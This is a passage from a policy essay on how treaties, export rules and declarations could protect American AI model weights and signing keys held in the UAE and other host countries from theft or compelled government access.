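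A new agreement could copy the rules on handling, visits and reporting without classifying anything. It would still need an explicit promise about compelled access, because an agreement on how a government treats secrets it has been given does not clearly stop its police from seizing a company's file.

### The UAE's chips

The United States has gone furthest with the UAE, first through a company agreement and then through its export rules. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi company that is now a partner in OpenAI's Stargate UAE. The companies consulted both governments in developing an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement on security and responsible use, which accompanied the deal. Despite its name, the agreement appears to bind Microsoft and G42, not the two states.

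The text is not public. Microsoft's Brad Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that a later phase could involve sending model weights to the UAE, and Microsoft said it could seek financial penalties against G42 through arbitration in London. That is better than having to sue in Abu Dhabi, but the penalties would not stop the Emirati government from ordering G42 to hand something over. G42's chairman at the time, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, was also the UAE's national security adviser, so the company's promise was not clearly separate from the state's.

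The export rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, came two years later and took effect on 10 July 2026. In it, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members qualify for the most generous licence exceptions. BIS still requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE, but it exempted Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The exemption does not cover Anthropic, nor does it cover Emirati state-owned companies in general.

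The exemption for G42 and Core42 lasts only until 6 April 2027, the date given in the Federal Register (some accounts give 10 April). In the introduction to the rule, BIS explains that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their status. Under the regulation itself, however, the authorisation expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, even if they have become U.S. companies.

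Nobody outside the government seems to know what it would mean for G42 to become a US company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that American export-control experts had never seen such a condition. It might require G42 to incorporate in a US state, sell a majority stake to an American company, or create a separate board for the most sensitive parts of its business. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. June Park, a political economist interviewed by EnterpriseAM, thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep its present status than to restructure.

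If G42 had an American parent company, the United States could fine the parent and regulate its shareholders, but the servers and most of the staff would remain in Abu Dhabi, under Emirati law. Registering G42 in Delaware would do even less, because the people who run the data centres would still answer to the same owners.

The rule is also legally one-sided. It binds exporters and the companies that receive the chips, which can lose their approval or face American penalties, but it contains no Emirati promise about compelled access. It refers to a cooperation framework that the two governments agreed in May 2025, but the full text does not appear to be public. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, August 2026) called it unclear what the United States had received in return.

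The United States benefits from having a BIS export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to stop the diversion of American goods. An officer who gains entry to a data centre can count chips and compare serial numbers, but would learn much less about whether anyone had copied a model.

The November 2026 rule on remote computing kept the exemption for preapproved companies in the UAE but added a condition that affects them too. According to Holland & Knight, exporters must get enough information from a foreign data centre about how it checks its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide it, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. Washington can get some information about who uses an Emirati site without a treaty, because NVIDIA and its distributors have to ask for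 it, but they do not have to ask who can copy a model.

The July rule places no security duty on model weights or signing keys in the UAE, and no such duty appears in the published accounts of the November conditions. The software and technology that the July rule covers relate to the chips and other controlled goods.

The UAE's status is less secure than it would be under a treaty. BIS did not have to give advance notice of the July rule or invite comments on it, and it could amend the rule in the same way. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, three months before the deadline for G42. EnterpriseAM reports that some Democrats have questioned whether a $500 million Emirati investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company influenced the chip approvals, and have promised to investigate.

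### Pax Silica

The broadest and weakest arrangement is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025. AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence* describes the declaration as non-binding. According to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* by ITIF, a Washington think tank, the initiative had 25 signatories by August 2026.

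On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a further pledge, the San Francisco Declaration, with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the UK. The full text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines "sensitive technologies" to include goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. The definition covers these only if their theft or illicit transfer threatens to give hostile actors a meaningful military, intelligence or economic advantage, or if their unauthorised transfer or misuse poses significant risks to the participants' security.

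The declaration names neither weights nor signing keys. Weights would easily fit this definition if they count as software. Keys fit less well, but the declaration also covers digital platforms whose "hostile control" would cause serious harm, and a stolen key could give an attacker such control.

The declaration also does not address compelled access. Suppose a British court ordered a London subsidiary to give the police a model. The police are not an obvious "hostile actor", and Britain would consider the transfer authorised even if the US Commerce Department had forbidden it. The declaration does not settle whose authorisation counts. The participants call protection "a shared endeavor" and reaffirm the importance of cooperating on enforcement, but they accept no specific duty and set no consequence for failing to help.

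The pledge may matter more for the meetings that follow. The participants resolved to set up working groups, and the five proposed topics include AI security and "safe harbors", a term the declaration does not define. The membership is promising because the UK, Singapore, India and the UAE already host American models. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. It is unclear whether they did.

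China objected to closed groupings in AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). VOA also reported on 16 November that an emergency channel for the United States and China to notify each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operating. If thieves took an American model to China, even a prompt official warning would therefore depend on direct contact between senior officials of the two governments.

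| Arrangement | Who is bound | What it protects | What follows a breach | Could it cover a developer's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia–Luxembourg agreement | Luxembourg, including its police and courts | Estonian government data and the rooms holding it | Protest, negotiation or an international claim | Only through a new treaty |
| Saudi draft law | Saudi authorities, if the law is in force | Data in approved hubs | Depends on the agreement with the foreign state, or on Saudi courts | Probably, as customer content in a virtual hub |
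| Security-of-information agreements | Both governments; contractors through clearances | Classified information | Consultation; the sender may stop sharing | Only if the government can classify them |
| Microsoft–G42 agreement | Apparently the two companies | Microsoft's technology; text not public | Financial penalties through arbitration in London | Possibly |
| UAE rule of July 2026 | Exporters and recipients | Chips and other controlled goods | Loss of approval; US penalties | No security terms for them |
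| San Francisco Declaration | Nobody, in law | Sensitive technologies, including software | Nothing specified | Only as a general aim |

### Should the sites be abroad at all?

These arrangements assume that American developers will keep building abroad, which is in dispute. Brookings warns that even close allies have laws and intelligence interests that may conflict with those of the United States. It compares the dependency that could result with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, and says the United States might have to make new commitments to defend data centres in unstable regions. An agreement with the host government cannot guarantee that a data centre will be safe from foreign missile attack.

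Brookings favors deciding case by case which assets and workloads can go to which countries, rather than ruling out hosting abroad. The decision would depend partly on who operates the site and how closely the host's aims match American ones. This seems right, though the paper only sets out questions for a longer project and doesn't yet rank any countries or workloads.

The opposing argument is that foreign data centres tie their hosts to the United States. The UAE's main AI sites depend on NVIDIA chips and on software from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that there is "a genuine lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf. If the United States refused to supply these countries, they might turn to Chinese technology, and Washington would lose whatever influence it had over how they use AI.

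Both sides have identified real leverage, but the two kinds work over different timescales. A host needs new chips and better models every few years, so the United States can influence its behaviour over a long relationship. In a sudden crisis, however, the host already has the building, the chips and perhaps a copy of the weights. Lock-in is therefore a good reason to supply chips and models that the United States could tolerate losing, but a much weaker reason to keep the most dangerous weights abroad.

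Host states have their own reason to fear depending on foreign models. The shutdown of Mythos and Fable in June 2026 also cut off customers in allied countries whose governments had done nothing wrong. It showed foreign ministries and banks that they could lose access to a model overnight because of a dispute in Washington.

A country that keeps its data centre at home can still lose access to a closed model if the developer can withdraw it. Open-weight models are a better defence, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. However, few Gulf companies seem to want a complete break from foreign technology. In The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, the head of Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company that helps governments run AI on their own infrastructure, distinguishes sovereignty from technological independence and remains committed to NVIDIA.

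President Trump added to the uncertainty on 20 November 2026, when he threatened American companies that build AI data centres abroad with "a tremendous tax". According to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, he argued that China would otherwise "take all of them", gave no details and said he had not yet told his officials. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) points out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Trump did not identify any other power he would use.

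Three days later his administration announced that it had approved the export of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) reports that up to 200,000 of them will go to data centres that American companies own there. That approval is hard to reconcile with a general ban on building abroad, and companies would be unwise to treat the tax as settled policy.

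A tax could also make custody worse. It would apply to American companies that build data centres, so they might rent space from foreign owners instead. Contractors would then hold their weights, and the United States has less control over contractors than over American companies' subsidiaries. A tax on every site would also treat a site in Frankfurt that serves an old model to customers the same as a site in the Gulf that trains a new one.

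A more useful bargain would address what each side fears. The host could promise not to compel disclosure of weights or keys at listed sites, and to let a local company tell its parent and the home government about any attempt. In return, the United States could promise to give notice before cutting off a model already running at those sites, so that the host has time to arrange a replacement. Britain accepted a similar limit in its CLOUD Act agreement, which it may not use to target American companies, though its domestic powers remain intact.

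Both governments would insist on an exception for national security, and a broad one would defeat the agreement's purpose. They could narrow it by requiring a minister to approve each use and to inform the other government before anyone copies a file or switches off a model. A determined host government could still take the weights in secret. But most officials in friendly states follow their own government's written commitments, and a manager in London who received an order would at least have a lawful reason to call colleagues in California.
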